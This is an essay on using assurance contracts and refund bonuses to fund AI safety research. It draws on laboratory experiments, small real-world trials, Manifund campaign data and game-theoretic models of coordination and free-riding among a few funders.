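A bonus can also help when two funders would each pay for the whole project but are waiting for the other to do so, though it has to be very large. If funders A and B each value the $10 million programme at $12 million, a 10 percent bonus could still leave B paying for everything. A 50 percent bonus would make A pay at least $2 million. They would have to pay equal shares only if the bonus reached 140 percent, and the organiser would then be promising almost $14 million in bonuses for a $10 million programme.

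### Bonuses in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) describes the first experiment on refund bonuses. Participants pledged simultaneously, and the experiment tested the effects of what they knew, bonus size and group size. Cason and Zubrickas report that participants responded to the bonuses as predicted, but with systematic deviations. The pattern fitted a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when the mistakes would cost them more.

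Cason and colleagues also tested bonuses in the two-minute campaigns that provided the evidence on slow starts. Each of the ten students in a group valued a project at between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and the threshold was 300. Two projects were always open at once, usually with different bonus rules. Some offered no bonus, some 20 percent on any pledge, and others 20 percent only on pledges made in the first minute.

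| | No bonus | 20% on all pledges | 20% on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus bill, counting all campaigns | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between their success rates could easily be due to chance, but paying only for early pledges was clearly cheaper. In failed campaigns, 22 percent of people gave nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8 percent with either bonus.

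Cason and colleagues also measured when each campaign reached the point where one person would gain by paying the whole remaining amount. With a bonus on all pledges, 94 percent of campaigns reached this point, compared with 65 percent without a bonus. But the median campaign that reached it took 110 of the 120 seconds, which left only 10 seconds for anyone to act. Paying the bonus only on early pledges cut the median to 58 seconds. Funders who can agree to extend a deadline have less need to limit the bonus this way.

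Smaller bonuses were less effective. When the bonus on early pledges was 10 percent, 44 of 90 campaigns (49 percent) succeeded. This is a problem for projects like the three funders', where the theoretical limit on the bonus rate is 20 percent. The students' projects were worth twice their cost on average, so their limit was around 100 percent and a 20 percent bonus was well within it. The experiment also can't show whether bonuses help people reject bad projects, because every project in it was worth funding.

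*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) tested whether bonuses can also show that a project is good. An organiser who knows their project is weak should expect to pay the bonus more often, and so should be less willing to offer one.

In this experiment, 168 students took turns as entrepreneurs and investors in groups with two of each. An investor could put $1 into each project, which went ahead only if both investors funded it. A good project then returned $3 to each investor, while a bad one returned nothing. Not investing earned a safe $1.50. The entrepreneurs knew which projects were good, but the investors had only a 25 percent chance of a warning about a bad one. In some sessions entrepreneurs chose whether to promise a $1 bonus to an investor who invested alone, and in others the computer assigned bonuses at random.

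When entrepreneurs could choose, they offered a bonus for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones. Investors who had received no warning invested 79 percent of the time when they saw a bonus and 23 percent when they didn't. Good projects got funded 46 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent when bonuses were assigned at random. Bad projects got funded about 13 percent of the time in both cases. So investors seem to have learned something about a project from the entrepreneur's choice to offer a bonus.

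I would be a mistake to carry this straight over to research institutes.

 

The students were investing for a private return, whereas a safety funder gets a public good. An institute with a rich backer could afford a bonus on a mediocre project, while a better institute might have no reserves to pay for one. The 2024 paper also notes that a generous bonus may reflect an entrepreneur's overconfidence rather than the project's quality.

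The newest experiment concerns landowners who hold out for a higher price when a developer needs several adjoining plots, much as a pivotal funder might hold out for a smaller share of the bill. *Breaking Ground* (2026), Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post about the work, reports that bonuses for owners who agree to a sale that then falls through reduce holdouts.

### Small trials with real money

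In January 2023 Arjun Panickssery offered to review Steven Pinker's book *The Sense of Style* if ten people each sent him $20. If fewer did, each would get back $25. Nine people paid, so he wrote no review and lost $45. Most of them paid after the blog Marginal Revolution mentioned the offer, and he suspected that some liked the novelty or were betting on failure.

Panickssery also suggested using the contract to fund a summary of a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Twenty readers would each pledge $20, enough to pay a freelance writer for about six hours. One commenter worried that donors would struggle to tell researchers exactly what they wanted, which a refund bonus doesn't address.

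Panickssery next tried to fund seven weekly dinners in Berkeley that July and August. He asked for at least $700 in total, in payments of $20 or more, and promised a 25 percent return if he fell short. He openly invited people who lived elsewhere to pledge if they thought he would fail. It is unclear whether he reached the target.

The best-known success is a campaign by Yaseen Mowzer, who writes on LessWrong as moyamo. In August 2023 he asked for $629 to spend a month building a website for dominant assurance contracts. He had lowered the target from a planned $829 after a prediction market implied only about a 30 percent chance of reaching it. Tabarrok then promoted the campaign in *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* on Marginal Revolution, telling readers that if they thought nobody would support it, they should pledge and make some money. Mowzer soon had nearly three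 times his target.

The bonus can't explain all of that, because people kept giving after the campaign had passed its threshold, when there was no chance of a bonus. Many of them were probably enthusiasts for the idea itself, an advantage that an ordinary safety project wouldn't have.

Mowzer launched the website, EnsureDone, in November 2023 with three projects, according to *Update #2 to “Dominant Assurance Contract Platform”*. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* describes it as already running and announces a grant to a similar site, Spartacus, as a backup. In May 2024, Cason and colleagues thought it was too early to judge. LessWrong's index *Assurance contracts* lists no posts about EnsureDone after the launch, although Mowzer had said he was unlikely to post there again. His profile still describes the site as available, but no results from its first three projects seem to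 be public.

The 2024 paper also reports that Próspera, a private city in Honduras, has used refund bonuses to pay for local public goods. But the idea, published in 1998, has rarely been used in practice. Mowzer agreed with a critic that the main obstacle was that people don't understand the offer and think it's a scam. Tabarrok and his co-authors also blame unfamiliarity, and note that the wheeled suitcase took years to catch on.

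### Who pays the bonus

A 10 percent bonus on a $10 million campaign could cost almost $1 million. An institute that relies on donors is unlikely to have that much to risk. In theory, the institute never has to pay the bonus. Cason and colleagues compare it to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without paying anyone. But a third of their campaigns failed even under the best bonus rule. Scaled up to a $10 million threshold, a failed campaign would have cost about $1.3 million with a 20 percent bonus on early pledges, and $1.8 million with a bonus on all pledges.

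An organiser can fund refund bonuses by asking for more than the project costs and using the margin from successful campaigns to pay for failures. Cason and colleagues assumed that a project with a threshold of 300 cost 273. On that assumption, the organiser's average surplus per campaign was 16.4 with bonuses on early pledges and 15.4 without bonuses, so the early bonuses roughly paid for themselves. With bonuses on all pledges, the surplus fell to 3.1. These averages are more useful to a platform running dozens of campaigns than to an institute running one, because a single failure could ruin the institute.

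A wealthy funder could guarantee the bonus instead. If it guaranteed $1 million and the campaign succeeded, the funder would keep the money, whereas a $1 million donation to the project would be spent. If the campaign failed, the $1 million would go to the other donors and would fund research only if they chose to spend it that way.

### Pledging only for the bonus

A bonus also attracts people who don't want the project. Their pledges count toward the threshold, so they risk having to pay for it. Suppose a campaign has $9 million of the $10 million it needs, and a speculator pledges $500,000 in the hope of a $50,000 bonus. If another funder then pledges the remaining $500,000, the speculator has spent $500,000 on a project they didn't want. Mowzer thinks betting on failure is irrational and expects people to learn not to do it.

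This reply is weaker near the deadline. If a campaign has raised only $4 million with an hour left, a speculator could pledge $3 million and be fairly confident of collecting a $300,000 bonus. Paying bonuses only on early pledges removes that opportunity, and capping the total bonus limits how much speculators can collect. When there are few funders, speculators are also easier to spot, and an organiser can restrict the offer to invited funders.

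### Secretly completing one's own campaign

Panickssery was one pledge short. He could have asked a friend to send the last $20, paid the friend back, and kept $180 instead of losing $45. An institute with $9.5 million in pledges and a 10 percent bonus to pay would face a similar temptation. If it secretly supplied the last $500,000, it would avoid paying $950,000 in bonuses and receive the $9.5 million.

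The donors might not mind much if the institute then did all the research it had promised. The danger is greater when the gap is large. An institute with $6 million in pledges could borrow $4 million, pledge it to itself, collect the $10 million and repay the loan. It would then have $6 million for a project that needs $10 million, which the threshold was supposed to prevent. A plain assurance contract has the same weakness, but the bonus makes it worse by penalizing an institute that honestly lets its campaign fail.

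An independent account holder who checks the source of each pledge would make this harder, and so would paying the institute in stages as it delivers the work. A handful of funders who know one another have a simpler check, because they would notice a $4 million pledge from someone unfamiliar.

### Funders who agree to let it fail

Funders who know one another can also collude more easily. The three could agree to stop just short of the threshold and share the bonuses. At a bonus rate of 10 percent, they would get almost $1 million between them but give up the $2 million by which the project's value exceeds its cost, so they would do better to fund it. They would gain more from letting it fail only if the rate were above 20 percent, the same limit as before.

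This assumes that failure is final. If a third party guaranteed the bonuses, the three foundations could let the campaign fail, collect almost $1 million, and then give the institute its $10 million directly. This would leave them almost $3 million ahead instead of $2 million, at the guarantor's expense. Three foundations could arrange this in one meeting, though thousands of strangers could hardly do so. The guarantor could protect itself by requiring pledgers to return the bonus if they fund the same project within, say, a year.

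Bonuses of a reasonable size also wouldn't stop free-riding by people who prefer to fund something else. A commenter told Mowzer that he might hold back because several AI safety organisations were better uses of his money, and Mowzer conceded that dominant assurance contracts don't solve this. A large funder is often in the same position. If it expects others to complete the campaign, a bonus paid only on failure gives it little reason to move money from the grants it prefers.

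## Choosing the threshold for a research project

An organiser usually has some choice about where to set the threshold, because few research projects need their entire budget to produce anything useful. The basic contract sets the threshold at the project's full cost, which assumes that a $10 million programme would achieve nothing with $9.9 million.

### When research has a real minimum

A need is lumpy if anything less than the full sum buys nothing useful. A team that wants its own computing cluster can't do much with half the building to house it. A landlord may insist on a year's lease. A new group needs enough money to hire its first few people, who probably won't leave secure jobs for three months' pay. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people and has since merged into Resolution.

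Other work is divisible, meaning it can grow by one researcher or one experiment at a time. Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI, planned two budgets for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), one of $4.1 million for about 13 staff and one of $5.1 million for about 16. Each extra person therefore costs roughly $330,000, about the same as the average for the first 13. A donor who pays for one of the three extra staff has funded something useful even if nobody pays for the other two.

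Computing can be divisible too, because teams can rent it. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation asked for $15,000 to build a safety benchmark, including $9,000 to run tests on 8 to 12 AI models. It told donors that partial funding would still produce a working first version.

Many projects are probably lumpy at first and divisible later. A refund is most useful for the lumpy part, where a lone donor could lose everything. If half the money buys half the research, a donor risks much less by giving alone.

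### A threshold as a bargaining device

An organiser may still want a threshold for divisible work. Suppose A and B each value a $10 million programme at $8 million, but $5 million now buys half of the research, which each values at $4 million. The gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| | B gives $5 million | B gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A gives $5 million | A +3, B +3 | A −1, B +4 |
| A gives nothing | A +4, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

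A does better by giving nothing, whether or not B gives, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither gives, although both would gain if both gave. The problem is now free-riding rather than a lack of assurance.

If the institute refuses to start with less than $10 million, neither funder can get half a programme without contributing. Each gains $3 million if both pledge and nothing otherwise, so pledging becomes worthwhile. The threshold is useful for bargaining even though the research could start with less money.

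A and B have to believe that the institute will enforce the threshold, but if only B pledges, the institute would much rather spend B's $5 million than return it. If A expects the institute to spend the money anyway, A won't pledge and will gain $4 million instead of $3 million.

An institute might also inflate its threshold to raise more money. If it could run the whole programme for $8 million but asks for $10 million, A and B could let the campaign fail and wait for a cheaper one, saving $1 million each. Strangers on a website might never suspect that the threshold is inflated, but a grantmaker who has funded the institute before has probably read its budgets and knows what it can do with less.

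A platform that returns the money automatically makes the threat more believable, but the institute can still start a second campaign with a lower threshold. When there are only a few well-informed funders, it seems better for the institute to tell them exactly what the last $2 million pays for. If it has no good explanation, the funders are unlikely to take the threshold seriously.

### Minimum goals on Manifund

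Manifund lets applicants choose their own threshold. They post a public proposal with a minimum, a larger funding goal and a deadline, and sign a grant agreement. They receive the money if donors pledge at least the minimum by the deadline and Manifund approves the project. Otherwise Manifund returns the pledges. Manifund must approve each project because it is a charity and can fund only projects that meet its legal requirements.

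Some minimums are far below what the project costs. Apart Research (2025), which trains people and runs AI safety projects, set a minimum of $10,000 and a goal of $954,800. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* puts the full goal at about twelve months of running costs, so $10,000 would have covered about four days.

AI Safety Camp, a remote programme where newcomers do research with experienced people, set a higher minimum relative to its goal. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations dollar for dollar, so $20,000 would have become $40,000. The camp's basic operating costs were up to $126,000.

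A low minimum makes sense for an applicant who has other funding or can work on a smaller scale. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records that Apart eventually raised $135,000 through the site. Donors would have gotten all of that back if the minimum had been $954,800. But a low minimum offers donors little assurance. The first person to pledge to Apart knew only that the project wouldn't take the money unless others gave a few thousand dollars.

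Manifund doesn't seem to publish a success rate, but we can estimate one roughly from its review of 2023. That year its open call attracted 150 proposals, and the site funded 54 grants in total. Some of those grants began with regrantors, experts to whom Manifund gives a budget, rather than with the open call. So at most 36 percent of the proposals received funding that year, and the true share was probably lower.

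A small, more recent sample consists of all 20 projects listed on Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* category page in early February 2026. Most concerned AI, but at least one didn't.

| Status | Projects | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Funded | 6 | $520 to $355,000, median about $45,000 |
| Still open | 12 | nothing for 7 of them, $145 to $365,000 for the rest |
| Closed without funding | 2 | nothing |

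Six of the eight finished campaigns succeeded, but eight is too few to give a reliable success rate, and the page may not have listed every failure. A success can also be small, as one of the six had raised only $520. The seven open projects that have raised nothing suggest that many proposals fail because no donor wants them, which a better threshold wouldn't fix.

The sums are small by the standards of the largest AI safety funders. By late November 2026, Manifund had sent $18 million to 520 projects, an average of about $35,000 each. Regrantors made 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, with a median between $6,000 and $7,000. Forethought received the most from them, with $365,000 from five regrantors, or about a ninth of the $3.25 million goal on its Manifund page. These campaigns are therefore weak evidence about how a $10 million contract between foundations would work.

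### Tiered requests

An organiser can describe what different sums would pay for instead of setting a single threshold. Forethought had enough money to run on its smaller budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue at that size until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. AI Safety Camp used similar tiers. Money above $126,000 would go toward longer-term planning and, if the total reached $180,000, another organiser.

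Neither of Forethought's figures was an assurance contract threshold, because missing one wouldn't trigger a refund. At $4.1 million a year, each $340,000 pays for about another month. A shortfall would leave Forethought with less time or fewer researchers, but the donations it received would still be useful.

An organiser could turn the tiers into a contract with two thresholds. The organiser would collect nothing if pledges totalled less than $2.4 million, and would collect pledges for the expansion only if the total reached $3.9 million. Bagnoli and Lipman's proposal to raise money in rounds follows the same logic.

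Tiers can also encourage free-riding. A funder who expects others to keep the institute open might pledge only to the expansion, where its money seems to make more difference. If every funder does this, nobody pays for the existing researchers. The organiser could accept pledges to the expansion only from funders who have also contributed to the baseline, but some funders might then give nothing.

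### When nobody knows the true minimum

A research institute may not know the minimum funding its project needs, because salaries, computing prices and the number of failed experiments are all hard to predict. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this kind of uncertainty can badly damage cooperation.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied groups trying to avoid a disaster that would happen if they contributed too little. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when people didn't know how much the group had to contribute.

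Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for the group. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips. With a threshold of 150, an equal share was ten chips at €0.10 and five at €1, which cost €6.

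The students announced non-binding pledges and then made their real contributions. Some groups knew the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a given range, and a computer chose the number afterwards.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
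| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none for certain, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Theory predicted the sharp drop between the second and third rows. When the group's total is already within the range, one more expensive chip costs a student €1 and earns back €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the range is 145 to 155, the chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 140 to 160, it lowers the risk by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so the student does better by keeping the money. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips.

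The same calculation works for a research project that doesn't offer refunds. Suppose a programme needs somewhere between $9.5 million and $10.5 million, with every amount equally likely. Once total contributions are in that range, each extra dollar raises the chance of success by one in a million. That increase is worth $8 to a funder who values the programme at $8 million and 10 cents to a donor who values it at $100,000.

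Two large funders would therefore keep giving until success was certain, while 160 small donors who together valued the programme just as highly would not. In general, a funder will top up an uncertain budget only if the range of possible costs is smaller than the value it puts on the project. This is an advantage of having a few large funders, at least if each values the project highly.

The experimental results may not apply directly to research projects. The students were anonymous, contributed only once and got no refund, whereas foundations can add money later if costs rise. An underfunded project also tends to produce less research, while a group that was one chip short suffered the full loss.

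An assurance contract gives funders a known threshold even if the true cost is uncertain, because the organiser announces a fixed amount. The uncertainty then affects whether the money raised will cover the research. If the organiser announces $9.5 million, the money may run out before the research is finished. If it announces $10.5 million, a successful campaign will fully fund the project, but the campaign is more likely to fail. The three funders who value their project at $12 million in total could still agree to $10.5 million. If the cost might reach $12.5 million, any threshold high enough to guarantee the research would exceed what the project is worth to them.

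*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. An organiser who can't give an exact minimum might therefore still do well to say roughly how much funding the work needs to be viable.

The 2012 result is also mildly encouraging for AI safety. Funders are often very unsure how much good a project will do. If they behave like the students, this uncertainty need not stop them from cooperating, as long as they know how much money the project needs.

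### Conditions on the recipient's progress

A funder can also handle uncertain costs by promising some of the money now and the rest only if the recipient needs it. Coefficient did this with its $160 million grant to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs.

About a third of the money is conditional, but this isn't an assurance contract because the condition doesn't depend on other donors. Coefficient was Resolution's only funder at the start, so it wasn't relying on others to pay, but it had reason to wonder how fast such a new organization could grow. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was established in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. Holding back $52 million limits what Coefficient commits to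 a team that may not find enough good researchers.

Some conditions depend on how much other people give. Mox, a workspace in San Francisco for people working on AI safety and other causes, wanted to raise at least $450,000. An anonymous donor offered to match gifts up to $100,000, but only if Mox could raise $50,000 or more. Mox could try to persuade people to give, but the decision was theirs, so it had much less control over meeting the condition than Resolution has over whom it hires.

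A funder can also wait to see progress without promising anything in advance. In 2023 one of Manifund's regrantors gave a team $200,000 for computing and other research costs. Two months later, after seeing its progress and learning that it still needed money, he gave another $200,000. This is more flexible than a formal condition, but the team can't safely plan around a second payment that nobody has promised.

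Conditions on progress don't solve the assurance problem when there are several funders. Suppose A and B each promise $5 million once an institute has hired ten researchers. If B withdraws, the institute may not be able to afford ten researchers, and then A's condition won't be met. A's promise therefore implicitly depends on B's money. It would be clearer to set a threshold for collecting the pledges and separate conditions for paying out the money.

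### The cost of a deadline

An assurance contract needs a deadline so that funders aren't committed forever, but waiting for it can harm the project. The institute can't safely hire people or sign a lease until it knows whether it will get the money. Forethought was interviewing researchers while it raised funds, and how many it could hire depended partly on how much it raised. Good candidates may well take other jobs if an answer comes two months late.

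Waiting for a campaign to close can be worse for a team that is running out of money. According to a $250,000 Manifund proposal for a guide to help governments prepare for advanced AI, the project's existing funding would run out in May 2026, and the project would then probably pause indefinitely. A campaign that closed in June might have reached its threshold too late to keep the staff.

A very short deadline isn't a good solution either, because funders need time to investigate. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, but the Resolution grant took six weeks. When several funders must all agree, the campaign has to stay open until the slowest one decides. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A delay of a few weeks matters less, but the delays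 can add up if a project has to run one campaign after another.

A failed campaign can do damage beyond the lost funding. Manifund shows how much each project has raised, and its category page lists unsuccessful ones under the heading "Unfunded Projects". AI Safety Camp's page for its twelfth edition showed no pledges with 41 days left. A visitor couldn't tell whether funders had rejected the camp, hadn't looked at it, or were giving another way. Since a slow start seems to have discouraged people in Cason and colleagues' experiment, some visitors may well have assumed that funders had rejected the camp.

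A campaign that raises $9 million of a $10 million threshold sends a much better signal than one that raises little, because it shows that several people were willing to pay. Experienced funders can also ask one another why a campaign failed instead of guessing from the total. Failure therefore probably harms a project's reputation most among new donors who have little other information.

The camp had faced a more serious deadline for an earlier edition. It had raised $6,000 of a $15,000 minimum, and it warned that if it missed the target, the organisers would probably move on to other work, and that reassembling the team later would be much harder. The camp survived, and a later appeal again warned that organisers might leave for new jobs. The risk may have been real both times, but funders who have seen a project survive one supposedly final deadline have some reason to doubt the next,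 especially if they expect a large funder to step in after a failure.

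## Few funders who know one another

AI safety funders seem well placed to use assurance contracts. They know roughly what the others would pay for, as Bagnoli and Lipman's favourable result requires. A single pledge can also decide whether a project happens, unlike in the large groups Mailath and Postlewaite study. Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers can easily talk to one another, and they will meet again over the next project, which gives each foundation a reason to keep its word.

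These advantages help most when funders doubt that the others will contribute, and much less when each hopes that the others will pay instead. Knowing how much the others value a project can make this free-riding worse.

### Three funders when two are enough

A small group doesn't guarantee that every pledge is pivotal. The three funders who valued a $10 million project at $5 million, $4 million and $3 million all had to take part. Suppose instead that A, B and C value it at $8 million, $7 million and $6 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but any two would, since even B and C together value it at $13 million.

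Assume that whoever pays divides the bill so that each payer gains the same amount. The gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| Who pays | A gains | B gains | C gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| A and C | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| B and C | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All three | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Each funder would rather split the cost three ways than two, but would most like the other two to cover it all. C gains $3.67 million when all three pay and $6 million when only A and B pay.

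An assurance contract deals with part of this. If the three pledge $4.33 million, $3.33 million and $2.33 million, none can lower its pledge without making the campaign fail. But C first has to decide whether to pledge at all. If C stays out, A and B do better to raise their pledges to $5.5 million and $4.5 million than to let the project go unfunded.

The problem arises because the project costs so little relative to its value. If it cost $15.5 million, no two of the funders could pay for it, and each would be pivotal again. Free-riding among a few funders is therefore likely to be worst for projects that are worth far more than they cost.

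Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, studied the decision to stay out of bargaining. The Coase theorem is, roughly, that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient result. Dixit and Olson objected that this assumes everyone takes part. In their model, people first decide separately whether to join the talks, and those who join then make the best deal they can.

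For A, B and C, this game has three stable outcomes in which two funders join and pay while the third stays away. Each funder would prefer to be the one who stays away, and the game doesn't determine which one does. In another equilibrium, each funder decides at random whether to join. A joins 69 percent of the time, B 55 percent and C 48 percent, and at least two of them join 61 percent of the time. So a project worth more than twice its cost goes unfunded almost four times in ten, even though the funders who join always reach a deal.

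That figure is probably too pessimistic for real foundations, because it is based on the assumption that they decide at the same time, only once, and without talking to one another first.

### What a phone call can settle

If A and B were the only funders and each valued the project at $8 million, they could probably coordinate with a phone call. Once A believes that B will pay, A wants to pay too. B has no reason to mislead A, because B gains nothing if A pays and B doesn't. A contract would add little beyond a record of who agreed to what.

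A call among all three funders is less reliable. Suppose they agree to share the bill, A and B pay a combined $7.67 million, and C then says its board has changed its mind. The institute is $2.33 million short, and either A or B would gain by covering the gap. C may expect this and break its promise. A contract that binds all three and collects their money at the same time prevents this.

But a contract binds only the funders who sign it. On the call, C can say that it has no money left this year, and the others can't easily check. A and B could draft a contract that takes effect only if C signs too, which would formally make C pivotal. But if C refused, they could replace it with a contract between the two of them, and each would gain $2.5 million. C therefore risks little by refusing unless A and B can convince it that they wouldn't go ahead without it.

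Repeated dealings between the funders help, though A and B can't exclude C from the benefits of published research, and letting the next project fail to punish C would hurt them as well. They can withhold smaller things, such as their notes on applicants or a share of the credit.

Funders who expect to work together often might do better to take turns. Over three projects like this one, each funder could sit out once. A would gain $12.5 million in total, B $11 million and C $9.5 million, compared with $11 million each if all three shared the cost of every project. C might reasonably ask for compensation. But only two foundations would have to investigate each project, which helps when grantmakers are short of time.

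### A fourth funder who would pay alone

A fourth funder, D, values the project at $12 million and would pay the whole $10 million if it had to. When D joins, the research is almost certain to happen, but A, B and C have less reason to contribute.

D could threaten to walk away unless the others pay $6 million. If they refuse, though, D gains $2 million by paying for everything and nothing by walking away. The others know this, so the threat isn't credible.

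D can't offer them a better deal either. If D pays for everything, A, B and C gain $8 million, $7 million and $6 million, and D gains $2 million. These gains total $23 million, the full amount by which the project's value exceeds its cost, so every dollar D saves must come from one of the others.

The institute still gets its money, but D has less left for whatever else it would have funded. Over time the institute may also suffer, because D has a reason to hide how much it values the project. If the others believed that D valued it at only $9 million, they couldn't count on D to pay alone. Knowing more about each other's values helps funders who lack assurance, but they can also use that knowledge to work out who would pay without them.

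If D expects future projects, it could also walk away from this one to persuade the others to contribute to the next. Walking away would cost D $2 million, but D would save $6 million if the others then contributed that amount to the next project. It is therefore worthwhile if D thinks it has more than a one in three chance of working. The institute whose project D abandoned would lose its research.

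D could also go first, by announcing that it will give $4 million and no more. A would then gain $2 million by paying the remaining $6 million, or B would gain $1 million by doing so. If D can hold to its announcement, its bill falls from $10 million to $4 million. But if A and B both hesitate, D would be $6 million better off if it came back and paid the rest, and it would face the same temptation on every later project.

 

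When research can grow gradually, having one donor move first can reduce its total funding. Varian (1994), in *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods*, showed that donors who give in turn never give more in total than donors who give at the same time, and can give less. Suppose D would pay for ten researchers if nobody else gave, and A would pay for seven. If they decide at the same time, D pays for ten and A pays for none. If D goes first and can commit to not giving later, it may prefer to give nothing and let A pay for seven, which saves D the cost of ten researchers but leaves the institute with three fewer.

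These models leave out the private benefits of going first. The LessWrong post *We need unhobbled donors* argues that early funders can shape a field's agenda, and that for existing donors, giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. A funder who wants that influence has less reason to wait.

### Waiting and paying in instalments

When two funders are each willing to pay the whole bill, each can also wait for the other to pay. The earlier pair both valued the $10 million programme at $12 million, so a funder gains $2 million if it pays and $12 million if it waits until the other does. Suppose each month of delay destroys 10 percent of the gain.

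Waiting one more month then costs a funder about $200,000, which is 10 percent of $2 million. If the other funder has a 2 percent chance of giving in that month, waiting also has an expected benefit of about $200,000, which is 2 percent of the extra $10 million. In the equilibrium where each funder has this chance of giving every month, the average wait is about two years. On average, each ends up no better off than if it had paid on the first day, and the delay wastes $10 million of the $14 million the two could have gained together.

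In *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) analysed a waiting game in which one person must act for everybody and each knows only how great a burden acting would be for them. The person with the smallest burden gives in first, so waiting at least selects the right person. Adding people makes each of them wait longer, because more others might act. But a larger group is also more likely to include somebody whose burden is small enough that they don't wait long.

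Foundations could try to avoid a standoff by paying in instalments, but then each may wait for the other to finish the job. Suppose A gives the first $4 million of the project's $10 million. The remaining $6 million is less than the project is worth to A or B, so either would pay it if the other clearly wouldn't. The project no longer needs both funders, so each can leave the rest to the other. If A ends up paying the rest, it will have spent $10 million on something it values at $8 million, although paying the last $6 million looked sensible once the first $4 million was spent. If A foresees this, it may never start.

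In *Joint Projects Without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) studied two partners who take turns contributing to a project and can't get their money back. They found that the partners may not complete the project even when it is worth more to them than it costs. If the partners instead make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the cost, they can complete projects they otherwise couldn't, because a partner who pledges early hasn't yet spent anything. An assurance contract has the same advantage over a series of ordinary grants.

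Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, were more hopeful about instalments. If A and B each give a small amount at a time and stop as soon as the other stops, neither risks more than its latest payment. They showed that contributors can finish a project this way if they are patient, care about it to a similar degree and have enough time. But giving nothing can also be an equilibrium, so A and B may never start. Small regular grants might work for an institute that can grow slowly, but they wouldn't help one that needs a computing cluster on its first day.

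### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract has one threshold, set by the organiser. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which contributors set their own conditions. Each potential contributor is asked for a fixed amount and names the smallest number of contributors, including themselves, with which they would pay it. The organiser then looks for the largest group whose conditions all hold. If three funders each offer a third of the bill on condition that all three pay, then all three pay, but if one of them makes no offer, none of them pays.

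A funder who chooses its condition carefully can't end up worse off than if nobody had contributed. Reischmann and Oechssler call such an offer "unexploitable". They proved that if funders make only unexploitable offers and keep revising them to make themselves better off, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no funder could do better without another doing worse.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) describes a successor that lets people vary how much they give. Each person makes two offers of the form "I'll give *x* if the total is at least *y*". Suppose three foundations give an institute $2 million, $1.5 million and $1.5 million a year. The first could offer $2 million if the total is at least $5 million, and $3 million if the total is at least $8 million. If the other two each offer $2.5 million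 on the same $8 million condition, the institute's budget rises to $8 million. If they don't, the first offer protects the existing $5 million.

Laboratory results for conditional offers are mostly encouraging. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) found significantly higher contribution rates with conditional offers than with ordinary voluntary giving in both settings tested. Oechssler and colleagues also found significantly higher contributions when participants had complete information, and almost 80 percent of outcomes were Pareto efficient. The important exception was that, when participants had incomplete information, conditional offers did no better than voluntary giving, though contributions stayed fairly high over time.

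The evidence for conditional offers is strongest when people know one another's values, as a few funders might. Sending two offers instead of one raised contributions in early rounds but made little difference later. The early increase could matter to foundations, which might get only a few rounds.

However, efficiency doesn't determine who pays. If A and B pay for the project and C pays nothing, the outcome is still Pareto efficient, because C would lose by contributing. Suppose A and B each offer a third of the cost on condition that C does the same, and C offers nothing. When they revise their offers, A and B each gain by offering half instead. C can therefore get the research for nothing by waiting. Conditional offers seem better at getting a project funded than at making everyone contribute.

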